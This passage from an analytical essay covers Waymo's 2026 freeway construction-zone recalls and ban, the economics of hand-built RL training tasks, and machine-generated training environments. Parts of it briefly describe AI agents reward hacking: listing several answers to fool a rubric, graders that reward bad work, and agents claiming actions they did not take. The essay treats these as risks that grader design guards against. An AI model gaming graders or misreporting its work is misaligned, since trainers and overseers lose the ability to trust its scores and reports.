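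Waymo has had a more patient owner. Brooks estimated its revenue at the end of 2025 at about $350 million a year, far less than the $5.6 billion it had raised for expansion. He thinks that if Waymo and Zoox both failed, American investors would stop funding driverless taxis for many years, even if the cars drove well.

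## Waymo and freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo's funding has let it keep working on problems that appear after a service opens. One was handling closed freeway lanes, which it fixed in 2026 and then had to fix again. Waymo began offering passengers driverless freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) describes a cautious start, limited to selected riders and to routes where the freeway was "meaningfully faster". Waymo has since stopped the freeway rides twice, both times after cars drove into construction zones.

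### What the cars got wrong

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's required explanation of a safety defect in its cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had taken steps to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the next lane and into active construction. A passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

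Waymo stopped freeway rides that week and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. It told the regulator that the cars had entered the construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they had not recognised the roadworks, or both. These faults need different repairs. A car that does not recognise a closure needs better perception or a better way of interpreting a row of cones. A car that recognises the closure but crosses the cones anyway, perhaps to avoid a merging truck, needs its priorities reordered. Waymo's wording leaves it unclear how many of the seven cars had each fault.

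The June update addressed both. According to the NHTSA filing, the update improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had strayed into a zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. It did not carry passengers on freeways again until late July.

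Waymo cars started driving into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes from a second federal filing, which lists at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later.

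| When and where (2026) | Cars | What they did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Passed ramp-closure signs into planned works | Limited freeway driving, improved awareness of closures |
| 18 May, Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into the closed lane beside them | Stopped freeway rides, updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
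| Days later, according to Wilkins | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides in every market |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, gives a slightly different date, saying that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Either this was a separate group of three, or one of the accounts has the order wrong. The order matters because, if Wilkins is right, the November update failed within days.

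Wilkins quotes the second filing as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is close to how Waymo described the faults in June. Most likely, the June update taught the cars to handle some layouts but not others. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the spring, when Waymo responded to cars passing ramp signs in Phoenix and a month later other cars drove between cones in California. The June update may also have cut the rate of entries, which then reappeared because the cars were driving many more freeway miles by October. Checking this would require a count of the construction zones the cars passed correctly, which neither filing seems to include.

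On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have covered a traffic break on an otherwise open road.

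The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing there with specialists at the wheel, ABC News reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already patched the hand-signal fault, but Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that it still had no final remedy for the freeway fault. The cars were still off the freeways at the end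 of November.

### A good average and a dangerous exception

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Waymo counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. The DMV nevertheless called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that judgment and Waymo's overall figures can both be right.

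The record counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that drive through roadworks without hitting anything. Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. But even if all 24 entries in the table ended harmlessly, the rule of thumb used earlier for flawless miles (3/n) would still allow an injury rate of about one in eight. The real uncertainty is larger, because cars that failed on the same day, perhaps at the same roadworks, are not independent trials.

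The average can also look good despite a serious problem in a small part of the driving. As an invented example, suppose that one mile in a thousand runs through freeway construction zones, that human drivers are equally safe everywhere, and that Waymo's cars have injury crashes at ten times the human rate in those zones. If the cars had 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on all other roads, they would still have 82% fewer overall.

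The record also provides little evidence of how safe the software version that failed in October was. Waymo installed that version between 16 and 29 June, and the 270 million miles end in June, so hardly any of them were driven with it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so older miles may come from a different system.

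A regulator has further reasons to act on the exception. The danger falls on road workers, who stand close to moving traffic and don't benefit from the car's good behaviour elsewhere. And because the cars run much the same software, a layout that one car mishandles can cause others to fail too, as the groups of five, seven and three suggest. The DMV statement in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a report by the local news site MyNewsLA, most emphasizes that the cars had kept entering work zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. A regulator can accept a company's explanation of one failure, but if the fix also fails, it has reason to doubt that the company has understood the problem.

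The ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's 82% advantage also holds on freeways, because some passengers will travel there in cars with human drivers instead. The overall record isn't enough to determine this. It would take separate crash figures for freeways, where the passenger service had run for only about six months before the first pause. The DMV also kept the restriction narrow, so Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, where it built up most of that record.

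The first pause seems to have hurt Waymo's business. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, estimates from state utilities commission data that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June. They rose to about 357,000 a week in September, with freeway access returning. Demand may have changed for other reasons too, but fixing a rare situation evidently involves lost service as well as engineering.

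### What the requests for help measure

In the same Californian data, Waymo's cars stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles and nearly 1,800 times a day. Hubbard puts the rate at 4.9 stops per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters.

The count is a fair measure of how much human help the service still uses. If the rate stays flat, stops increase in proportion to miles, so Waymo needs either more remote staff or quicker answers from them. Gaining a nine on this measure would mean one stop in about 2,060 miles, and Waymo made no progress towards that in the third quarter. However, one quarter is a short time, and the driving changed as freeway trips came back and the share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. The flat rate could therefore hide an improvement in the software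 if the new driving was harder, or a decline if much of it was easy repositioning on quiet streets.

The rate of remote stops is less useful as a measure of danger. Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the two quarters, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The collision rate dropped from about 10 per million miles to 6, while the rate of remote stops did not change. Many stops may be harmless requests for confirmation, like those at dead traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo can also change the rate of stops by adjusting how readily its cars stop for help, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better driving.

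Most importantly, the count leaves out the failures that got Waymo banned. A car stops for help only if its software detects that something is wrong. In the cars that drove between the cones at speed, the software either did not recognise the closure or gave it too low a priority, so they did not stop to request help, which would have been safer. The remote-assistance rate therefore covers only the part of the long tail that the software can already identify as difficult. It cannot be used to estimate the rest, which is the part Koopman worries about.

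### Turning the rule into a test

"Do not enter a closed work zone" is a clear driving rule, and anyone watching a video of a car among the cones can see that the car has broken it. For a single layout, the rule is also easy to turn into a grader. Engineers can mark the closed stretch of road in a simulator and check whether the car enters it, which gives a verifiable reward.

The simple grader becomes unreliable when the layout changes. In Phoenix the closure began with signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area it began with cones beside an open lane. Wind or a passing truck can knock cones over, and workers sometimes leave them on the shoulder when no lane is closed. A worker may also wave traffic through the cones, and the grader then marks the car as failing for correctly entering the closed lane. Engineers can add an exception for this, but only after they think of it or see it happen.

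The rule can also conflict with others. When Waymo wrote that its cars had "inappropriately" put other hazards first, it implied that doing so is sometimes appropriate. If a truck is about to hit the car and the closed lane is empty, crossing the cones may be safest, much as running the red light was in the earlier example. The test then has to compare the two dangers as well as check the car's exact position. Giving construction zones higher priority, as Waymo did in June, can also make a car brake hard on an open freeway whenever it detects a few stray cones. This is dangerous too, so a good test has to penalise false alarms as well as entries into closed zones.

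Other Waymo recalls point to the same difficulty in choosing a response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a car on a faster road may detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The hand-signal fault of November 2026 looks similar, since the car again moved before it had permission. A general skill of waiting until released would cover both cases. Waymo had to recall its cars for each, which suggests that its changes for school buses did not fully carry over to police officers.

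This makes the kinds of situation in a long tail harder to count. The June update treated freeway construction zones as one kind, but the autumn entries suggest that they are many kinds, some of which nobody had distinguished until a car handled them wrongly. The number of kinds therefore depends on what the system can generalise across, and engineers may learn that only after a fix has failed.

The DMV now has to judge the next fix. It wants evidence that the cars will notice and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards in all the conditions they are designed for, but the DMV's public statement includes no pass mark. Suppose it wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in every thousand closed zones it meets. By the rule of thumb above, Waymo would have to show about 3,000 encounters in which the car stayed out of the closed zone. The result would apply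 only to the mix of layouts tested, so 3,000 passes by the same roadworks would not be enough, and road crews keep setting out new layouts.

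## What a hand-built training task costs

Waymo has not said what its construction-zone fixes cost. Prices for AI agent training tasks are easier to find, because AI companies buy many of these tasks from outside suppliers, and both buyers and suppliers have talked about what they pay or charge.

### How a supplier makes and checks a task

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, hires professionals to create training data. In a summer 2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described how the company builds a legal task. Lawyers from large firms start with a project they once worked on. They write a scenario and outline its data room, the store of messages, emails and files that such a project produces. AI models help write the documents. To complete the environment, Mercor loads them into copies of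 Google's office software, where the agent can open and search them.

The lawyers then write the prompt and a rubric for grading the answers. In Foody's example, the agent has to compare the maximum liability of two companies under a petroleum law, taking into account everything in the data room.

If the model fails every attempt at the finished task, the task may be too hard for it or impossible. A document could be missing, the prompt could be ambiguous, or the grader could reject correct answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without the author's help, can show which is true. If the expert succeeds, the task is feasible and the model may learn it later. The check is expensive because a second expert spends time repeating work already done.

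The supplier also has to set the difficulty. Foody looks for tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16. If a task is too easy, its author can add documents or change the instructions partway through. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a finance task with both features. The agent has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal change. Halluminate, the supplier, gave seven leading models 88 tasks from company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51%. Some errors came from relying on information that later documents had replaced.

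Repairing the grader can take longer than writing it. If the rubric for the petroleum task gave credit to any answer that contained the right sum, an agent could list several sums to get it. The lawyer would then have to require a single final figure, run the model again and look for the next loophole. Mercor runs ten attempts at a task, scores them, and has software and people check whether the scores match the quality of the work. A founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

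This checking limits how fast suppliers can grow. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that managing experts and controlling quality was hard, but finding experts was not especially hard. One researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do their work. Another complained that many suppliers produce buggy website copies that are useless for training. One founder said the company could earn more if it could make more tasks at the required quality. A laboratory that doubles its budget therefore may not get twice as many good tasks, at least in the short run. Suppliers have since grown a great deal. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many of the resulting tasks were sound.

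### Prices in 2026

Barber and Denain's interviews also covered prices. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) added figures for website copies, and Foody gave Mercor's prices in the summer. The newest figures come from *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026), an article about a Paris company that turns other firms' emails, chats and project files into training environments.

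| What the buyer gets | Price | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| One very complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
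| One legal task | $2,000 | Summer 2026 | Sequoia Capital |
| One task, full range at Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Summer 2026 | Sequoia Capital |
| Licence to one organisation's records | $50,000 to $1 million | December 2026 | Shao |

A copy of a website or office program can support hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 website copy supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500 per task for the same number of tasks, which is about what a task itself costs.

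Most of a task's price goes to labor. In Foody's example, an expert spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour, so Mercor spends $1,500 before adding its margin. But pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that on 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour on the platform Surge AI and $24 on Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. At these rates, ten hours of expert work could cost from $240 to $4,000.

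These prices do not show that a comparable task became more expensive during 2026. Mercor's $2,000 for a legal task is at the top of the range Barber and Denain heard, and Mercor's full range extends beyond theirs at both ends. Contract terms could also explain gaps of this size, since exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence. A fair comparison would need prices from two different years for the same kind of task, at the same difficulty and on the same terms, and nobody seems to have published them.

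Mercor's revenue gives a rough upper limit on its average price per task. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, or about $102 million a month, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Foody said that "certain frontier labs" might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such lab would have accounted for nearly all of Mercor's monthly revenue. By the time of the talk, annualised revenue was about $2 billion, or $167 million a month. If two labs were then buying 50,000 tasks each per month, the average price was below $1,700, and probably well below, because Mercor had other customers and sold other things.

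Total spending has clearly risen. Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times that of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Ooak reached annualised revenue of $100 million with about 30 employees, and Halluminate reached the "mid-eight figures" with nine. But spending could grow this fast without any increase in the price per task, if laboratories bought more tasks.

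Estimates of what individual laboratories spend differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, written by an investor in the field, put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year and expected it to grow three to five times into 2026. Even at the top of that forecast, $1 billion looks high for those two categories. Lawfare reports that laboratories together spend billions a year on environments, which Mercor's revenue makes plausible. But OpenAI forecast that it would spend $500 million on all training data in 2026 and less in later years, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast decline suggests that OpenAI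 does not expect each improvement to need ever more expensive data. It may also mean that OpenAI expects to pay suppliers less, since Kourabi and Patel report that it is building its own team to produce the data.

### Mechanize's $2,400

In August 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, predicted that tasks would soon become much more expensive (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu 2025, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*). They based the prediction on how much computing a laboratory does for each task. They started with the price of output from Grok 4, then a leading model, which was $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They reasoned that a company could sell its computing at that price instead of using it for training.

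An attempt at a difficult task took about 100,000 tokens at the time, and the length was growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. One attempt would then cost $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a training run would spend $480 on computing for each task. Laboratories use a task in several experiments and final runs, and five uses would bring the total to $2,400.

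Erdil and colleagues argue that saving money on the task is a mistake when computing costs much more than the task does. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of $100 tasks teach the model something useful, compared with 80% of $1,000 tasks. If the laboratory spends $2,400 on computing for each task, a useful task costs a total of $6,250 with the cheap kind and $4,250 with the expensive kind. If it spends only $100 on computing, the totals are $500 and $1,375. In this example, the expensive tasks are the better purchase once computing exceeds $800 per task.

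The example assumes that the laboratory spends the full $2,400 even on bad tasks. If it can recognise them after the first run and drop them, it wastes only $480 on each. A useful task then costs about $3,370 if the laboratory buys cheap tasks and $3,770 if it buys expensive ones, so the cheap tasks are again the better value. How well the argument holds therefore depends on what is wrong with the cheap tasks. A laboratory will quickly notice a task that the model never solves, but it may not notice a grader that rewards bad work, because the scores rise as expected.

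Erdil and colleagues expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. When that year ended, in August 2026, Mercor was charging $2,000 for legal tasks and up to $10,000 for others. The forecast was right for demanding professional work but, judging by Mercor's revenue, too high for the average task. Erdil and colleagues also predicted a move from low-paid contractors to experts, and Foody describes the same change. Mechanize and Mercor both sell to laboratories and benefit if buyers believe that good tasks have to be expensive. Mechanize's post ends with an advertisement for engineers to build environments.

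The computing estimate is reasonably close to a reported figure. Foody described a training run of GLM 4.7, an open model, that used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing, or roughly $280 per task. This is a little over half the $480 that Erdil and colleagues assumed for one run. The model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. Five such runs would use about $1,400 of computing per task, much closer to the $2,000 price of the task.

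The computing cost per task need not keep rising, even if attempts get longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, partly because newer models need fewer tokens for the same work. That could cancel the fivefold yearly growth in attempt length that Erdil and colleagues extrapolated. The computing cost per task would then rise only if laboratories chose tasks whose difficulty grew faster than efficiency, or gave each task more attempts.

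### What a billion dollars buys

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a lower estimate two weeks after Mechanize's post. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000 of computing. Mechanize's total of 320 attempts, 64 in each of five runs, is well within that range, so the two estimates disagree about the cost of each attempt.

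In the comments, Greenblatt explained that labs also train on many smaller tasks, and that the price they charge customers can easily be three times what computing costs them. He thought Mechanize had overstated what companies would soon spend on the average environment, perhaps by ten times or more, though less so for the best ones. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objected that Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Mercor's run falls between these estimates. If each task got 100 attempts, the number Foody gave as an example, each attempt cost about $2.80.

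Greenblatt also expected laboratories to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL computing. He argued that they already know how to buy more computing, but that it is hard to scale up the production of good environments quickly. That difficulty matches what Barber and Denain heard about quality control. OpenAI's figures are roughly compatible with Greenblatt's estimate. Barber and Denain put the company's 2026 computing budget for research and development at about $19 billion. If RL took about a quarter of that, the company's $500 million for data would be about a tenth of its spending on RL computing. The actual share is not public, and the $500 million covers more than environments.

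Greenblatt worked out how many environments a laboratory could afford with $1 billion, about a thirtieth of OpenAI's total spending in 2025. It would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, with about an hour of a software engineer's time spent on each one. The same sum would buy 1 million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

The choice among these depends on how many kinds of situation each environment covers. If each one fixed the agent's failures in exactly one kind, a developer facing the heavier tail from the first section (frequencies proportional to i^-1.5) would reach about 99.8% success with 100,000 expensive environments and 99.98% with 10 million cheap ones, which is a tenth as many failures. But Greenblatt expects developers to make environments in batches of similar ones, and 10 million environments in batches of 100 might cover only 100,000 kinds. The cheap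 option would then cover few, if any, more kinds than the expensive one, though it would give the agent more practice on each.

### Why a task might become more expensive

Harder tasks cost more to make, so a rising price per task would not by itself be evidence of a long tail. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that the complexity of its environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to stay useful for training the best models. At that rate, complexity grows about three- to fourfold a year. Foody expects suppliers to move on to tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If making and checking a 100-hour task took as long as doing it, the labour would cost $15,000 at $150 an hour. But a model that learned to do such work would also be worth more. If the price of a task and the length of the job it teaches both grow tenfold, a laboratory pays the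 same for each hour of work it automates.

Larger computing budgets can also raise prices, for the reason Erdil and colleagues gave. A laboratory would then choose to pay for better graders and more checking, even if common, easily built tasks were still plentiful.

The long tail starts to matter when a laboratory has used up the common jobs and has to build tasks for rarer ones. It then pays for tasks that help fewer users or require source material that is harder to find. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups solely to turn their private code into training environments, which suggests that public code no longer supplies enough good tasks. Ooak will pay extra for especially rare records. Lawfare describes laboratories that test their models, find what they still cannot do, and return to suppliers for more.

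None of this is strong evidence that the tail is heavy. Laboratories would keep ordering new tasks under any of these explanations, and lawyers are expensive because they can earn a lot elsewhere, even if their work is common. The long tail can also raise costs while the price per task stays the same. If 50,000 tasks at $2,000 each remove half as many of a model's failures this year as they did last year, removing each failure costs twice as much. Laboratories can measure this cost, but it cannot be calculated from suppliers' prices and revenues.

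### How often a niche task has to recur

Before agents became common, the economists Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in computer vision. *Beyond AI Exposure* examines when it is cheaper for a firm to build a vision system than to keep paying people to do the same visual work. In one hypothetical example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of building and maintaining the system. The system saves money only above a "minimum viable scale", the amount of use at which its average cost equals that of human labour.

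At the costs of the time, automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the wages that American businesses paid for vision tasks. Under the study's formula for data, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as many examples, which makes high accuracy extremely expensive. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, automating vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms.

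*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, also considers firms that automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. It estimates that when each firm builds its own system, about 11% of the pay for vision work is for work worth automating, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. The share rises sharply when all firms doing the same task use one system, because they split the development cost. AI laboratories can spread the cost this way because they sell the same model to everyone. A laboratory can add up the savings of every bakery in the country, but a niche job still has to recur often enough across all customers to justify the development cost.

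Suppose a lab wants its agent to fill in customs forms in an obscure piece of shipping software. It pays $20,000 for a copy of the software and $50,000 for 50 tasks at $1,000 each. Computing, at Mercor's $280 per task, adds $14,000, for a total of $84,000. The job takes a worker an hour and costs $50, and whenever the agent fails, the worker does it instead. If training raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 90%, it saves an average of $15 each time the job comes up. (This ignores the cost of running the agent and of noticing its mistakes.) The savings cover the $84,000 after 5,600 uses. If the software changes after two years and makes the environment obsolete, breaking even takes 2,800 uses a year, or about 54 firms that each do the job once a week.

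The laboratory would need more customers than this because it would collect only part of the saving. If it earned a fifth of the $15, it would need 28,000 uses, or about 270 firms. If the software were as complex as Slack and a faithful copy cost $300,000, the laboratory would need more than 120,000 uses.

An environment for a more valuable job can pay for itself even if the job is much rarer. Suppose the job takes a lawyer ten hours at $400 an hour and the tasks cost $2,000 each, with everything else as in the original example. The total cost rises to $134,000, but the extra saving is now $1,200 per use. The environment therefore pays for itself after 112 uses, or 560 if the laboratory earns a fifth of the saving. This helps explain why suppliers have concentrated on software, law and finance.

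Transfer also reduces the value of a dedicated environment. If training on other tasks had already raised the agent's success rate on the customs forms to 85%, an environment that raised it to 90% would save only $2.50 per use and would need 33,600 uses to pay for itself. Shao notes that transfer could reduce demand across the market in the same way.

Without transfer, building environments for rarer jobs quickly becomes uneconomic. If the customs forms are the hundredth most common job of their kind and recur 2,800 times a year, and frequencies follow the i^-2 rule from the first section, the thousandth most common job recurs only 28 times a year. An environment that improved the agent by the same amount on that job would save $840 over two years, less than the price of one $1,000 task.

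## Training environments built by machines

When people build training environments by hand, a laboratory soon reaches jobs too rare to repay the cost of training an agent to do them. Language models can now write much of what the suppliers sell, including the software, sample data, tasks and tests. Whether this is enough to cover a long tail depends on how fast the price of covering one more kind of situation falls. For each additional nine of reliability to cost the same as the last, that price has to fall tenfold per nine with the i^-2 tail and a hundredfold with the heavier i^-1.5 tail.

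### Rebuilding existing software

In June 2025, the founders of Mechanize proposed making training tasks out of existing software, a method they call replication training (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*). The agent receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. Grading is simple because a test can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The proposal starts with small command-line tools, such as ones that implement obscure encryption algorithms, and moves on to websites, professional software and games.

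The title refers to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on so much text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples, and often beat models trained specially for one of them. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the stage before GPT-3, when developers trained models on a few narrow tasks and the resulting skills didn't carry over to others. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. If they are right, each new environment would help agents handle many situations that nobody had built an environment for, and the length of the tail would matter much less.

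They also estimate how much experience this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Training with a thousand times as much RL compute, roughly what leading models then used for pretraining, would require about 6,000 years of such work, which they round to 10,000 as an order of magnitude. Having experts write those tasks would cost about $13 billion if each hour of work took an hour to write at $150, the hourly rate in Mercor's example, but existing software removes much of that labour.

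The proposal gives no price per task and includes no experiment, so it reports no improvement on held-out tasks. Barnett and colleagues admit that writing good tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need to copy software exactly. They also doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labour, because an excellent programmer may still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

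By spring 2026, agents had become very good at this kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving agents two large software projects and getting what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. He found them especially good at replacing existing software. He thinks this is because an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. He also thinks that agents' judgement is still poor in many fields, improves much more slowly, and does not carry over well from one field to another. That counts against the GPT-3 comparison so far, although only the laboratories know how much replication training their models have had.

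### A language model in place of the environment

Replication training still needs real programs to run. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replace the environment with a language model. Their system, DreamGym, uses a small model trained on recorded sessions to predict the result of each action. When the agent clicks on a product, for example, the model describes the page that would appear. At the end, it gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent has completed the task. This means nobody has to program a website or a grader. The model also writes new tasks by varying those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

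The researchers then tested the agents in the original environments. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one model succeeded 64% of the time after training only in DreamGym. The same model reached 65% after ordinary GRPO training on 80,000 real steps, and 75% after DreamGym training followed by 5,000 real steps. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DreamGym training alone reached 66%, compared with 71% for ordinary training.

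DreamGym's advantage was greatest on WebArena, a set of realistic websites that are hard to reset between attempts. Agents trained in DreamGym succeeded on 9% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model and algorithm, compared with 5% to 7% for agents trained on the websites themselves. (Chen and colleagues mention success rates above 30%, but their results table shows none.) Training took between a third and a fifth of the usual time, though they don't report the cost in dollars.

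These results show that an imitation can be good enough to learn from, but the agents were tested in the same environments that the recordings came from. The evidence on new environments is mixed. Agents trained in an imitation shopping environment did better on WebArena than models trained to copy recorded WebArena sessions. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from websites to household tasks.

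### Echoverse's twelve worlds

Microsoft's *Echoverse*, from July 2026, has fewer but more detailed environments. It consists of twelve working applications, or "worlds". Ten imitate common products such as email, banking, medical records and holiday rentals. The other two each drill a single skill, either choosing dates or setting nested search filters. A largely automated pipeline writes each application, fills its database, generates tasks and tries them out in a browser.

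Grading relies on the database. For tasks that ask a question, the pipeline computes the correct answer with a query when it creates the task. For tasks that require an action, the grader compares the database before and after the agent's attempt, so an agent that reports closing a support ticket gets no credit unless the ticket's record has changed.

Microsoft changes the worlds during training because it treats every failed attempt as possible evidence of a fault in the world. In the holiday-rental world, a broken control for the number of guests prevented correct bookings from registering. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In the chat world, the grader no longer matched the data, and fixing the mismatch raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%. Microsoft trains the agent only on the failures that remain after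 these repairs.

Training on all twelve worlds raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on tasks in those worlds from 36.5% to 67.1%. On two live-website benchmarks that were not part of the training, its scores rose from 66.5% to 71.5% and from 40.5% to 43.4%. Nearly all of these gains came from imitating successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much larger model. Microsoft then ran RL in five of the worlds, which raised the score on held-out tasks in those five from 58% to 69%. Microsoft does not report the costs.

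In one experiment, practice with some types of date picker raised a model's success on types it had never seen from 34% to 54%, so an environment built around one control can cover many versions of it. In another, training in a shallow copy of Hugging Face left the success rate on the live site at 48%, while training in a deeper copy, with tasks whose early steps affect the later ones, raised it to 65%. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the shallow copy lowered the rate from 80% to 75% and the deeper one raised it to 85%. The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, and on a test of that size a five-point drop would be about two tasks, so the harm from the shallow copy is much less certain than the benefit of the deeper one.

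### Environments by the thousand

The largest collections come from code repositories, because programmers have already recorded millions of problems there with their solutions. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with about 572,000 proposed changes to Python projects on GitHub. Language-model agents rebuilt the software as it stood before each change and wrote a script to test the change. The pipeline kept an environment only if the script failed before the programmer's change and passed after it, and another agent found no sign that the script had skipped the real tests.

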